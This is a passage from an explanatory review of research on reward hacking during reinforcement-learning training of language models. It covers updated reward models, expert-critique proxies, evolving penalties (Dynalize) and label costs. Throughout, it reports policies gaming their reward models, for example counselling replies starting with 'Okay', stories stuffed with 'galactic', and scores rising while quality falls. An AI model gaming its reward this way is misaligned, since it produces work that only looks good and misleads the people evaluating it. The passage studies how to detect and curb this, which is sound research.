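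A second test used ten numbers, with a small neural network as the reward model. Standard training first approached the best choice and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. In both tests, the correction gave the policy access to the true value. The tests support the analysis of what goes wrong, but they don't show that a developer without this access could fix it.

Simpler changes also helped in the second test. Using a larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all the earlier training data. Increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all the data, which suggests that developers should try this before adding a steering term.

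The language model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 prompts. The model wrote eight short responses to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. An unchanged copy of a Llama-3.2-1B model supplied the preference labels, based on the probability it assigned to each response. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

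| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labelling model vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The correction with the larger gain used the labelling model's evaluations of all eight responses, whereas standard training needed a label only for the selected one. The lookahead result is the fairer test of foresight, but its gain was modest and came from a single training run. The labels also rewarded text to which the original model assigned high probability, so some of the improvement may come from staying closer to that model. None of the comparisons included a policy trained on a fixed reward model, so they don't show whether standard updating was better or worse than no updating.

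### Fresh judgments from an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updated the overseer with detailed criticism from an expert. They studied tasks where experts can judge the work well but have time to judge only a little of it. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert critiqued each piece and then scored it out of 100.

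A copy of the model in training provided the proxy reward by grading the work in place of the expert. Ye and Benton tried two ways to update this copy.

- **New grading instructions.** A strong model wrote several sets of instructions based on the expert's critiques, and the researchers kept the three sets that agreed best with the expert on other samples. They then trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and had the expert score about 100 new samples after each stretch. If the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped, collected new critiques and rewrote the instructions. Otherwise they continued training.
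- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. They updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for a decline, because these proxies were harder to exploit.

Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the research plans by 18. The table shows each method's success as a share of that improvement, and how many times fewer expert samples the method needed than direct training.

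| Update to the proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The researchers used the expert to find the unaided proxy's best checkpoint, which gave that proxy some advantage, but fine-tuning was still far better in both tasks. Rewriting the instructions helped Qwen3-8B, but its stories hardly improved after the first rewrite. For Haiku 4.5, the new instructions were no better than the original proxy, which was already a fairly good judge.

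The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

The researchers also took the fine-tuned story graders from different rounds and used each to train Qwen3-8B from the beginning. The first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full improvement, but the second- and third-round graders did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from early in training, and the later graders agreed better only on stories from after several hundred steps. This is good evidence that the updates taught the later graders about behaviour the first had never seen, although they also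 had more data.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The same expert supplied the corrections and measured their success, so the experiments could not detect a mistake that the expert made consistently.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left the reward model alone and added penalties as new problems appeared. Their method, Dynalize, needs no new human judgments. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses and their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the flaw in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list:

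reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling clients and, separately, to write stories. The reward models had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists and story readers. The researchers measured quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for creative writing (scored from 0 to 100). The final scores below are averages over the last 50 of 200 training steps.

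| Training reward | Counselling, best → final | Writing, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.39 | 58.9 → 56.0 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 → 3.84 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

The final scores with Dynalize were higher than the best scores without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have matched them. The Dynalize policies scored lower on the reward model itself.

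Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize found 20 flaws in the counselling replies, including asking several questions at once. By the end of training, replies from the run without penalties contained more than four of these flaws on average, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured policies that had learned its preferences. When two other models rescored the counselling conversations, Dynalize's advantage was equal or larger. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for the stories, and no human evaluation for either task.

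They also tested whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties. They made about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred response had a high score and triggered no penalty, while the other triggered at least one. Adding these to the original 30,000 or so examples raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

A policy trained on the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse while its score kept rising. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone, and most of the flaws it found in this setting were new. One round of retraining was not enough, but the experiment didn't test repeated retraining of the kind Wolf and colleagues studied. The judgments in the new pairs also came only from the old reward model and the penalty judge, with no new ones from psychologists.

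### What each update adds

An expert can add knowledge that both the policy and the proxy lack. Another model can also do this, but only for flaws it can detect. Dynalize can't correct a mistake that its penalty writer shares with the reward model. It also can't directly raise the score of a good response that the reward model underrates, because it only subtracts points. And it can't act on a flaw until the flaw appears in several responses, by which time training has already started to reinforce it.

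New responses from the policy show where a reward model needs better judgment, but they don't supply that judgment. A record of training can't on its own show which rewarded responses are wrong, as the analysis of flawed rewards showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models which generate all their own reward signals often fail to become reliable judges without human preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into a new form of reward hacking. The lookahead correction of Gauthier and colleagues is an intermediate case because it adds no new judgments but makes further use of the labels that train the reward model.

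### The cost in labels

Updating can reduce the total number of labels that training needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on simulated human preferences. With a fixed reward model, they needed more than 200,000 comparisons to match what their best method achieved with fewer than 20,000. In that method, they updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and they selected the pairs of responses where the reward model was most uncertain. Updating without selecting pairs this way also beat the fixed reward model, but by less.

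In earlier methods of this kind, frequent updates led performance to collapse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They project that a million comparisons would eventually replace a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

Choosing examples carefully did not always help. Ye and Benton found that, for writing new grading instructions, selecting the samples on which the proxy's grades varied most, or on which its grades differed most from the expert's, was no better than selecting at random. Those instructions drew on only five to ten examples at a time, and most of the expert's work in that method went into choosing between instructions and checking for over-optimisation. Even their smallest fine-tuning run for the stories began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each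 update, which would be a lot of work for human specialists.

Dynalize needs no new human labels, but it requires a lot of computation. In a run of 200 steps with 512 responses each, the judge has to check about 100,000 responses.

All the experiments with fresh labels used a model in place of a human judge. People tire and disagree with one another, and Wen and colleagues found that they can become worse at judging a policy as training makes it more persuasive. If an expert begins to approve persuasive mistakes, each update will train the proxy to approve them too, and the check after every 50 steps will show the expert's scores rising.
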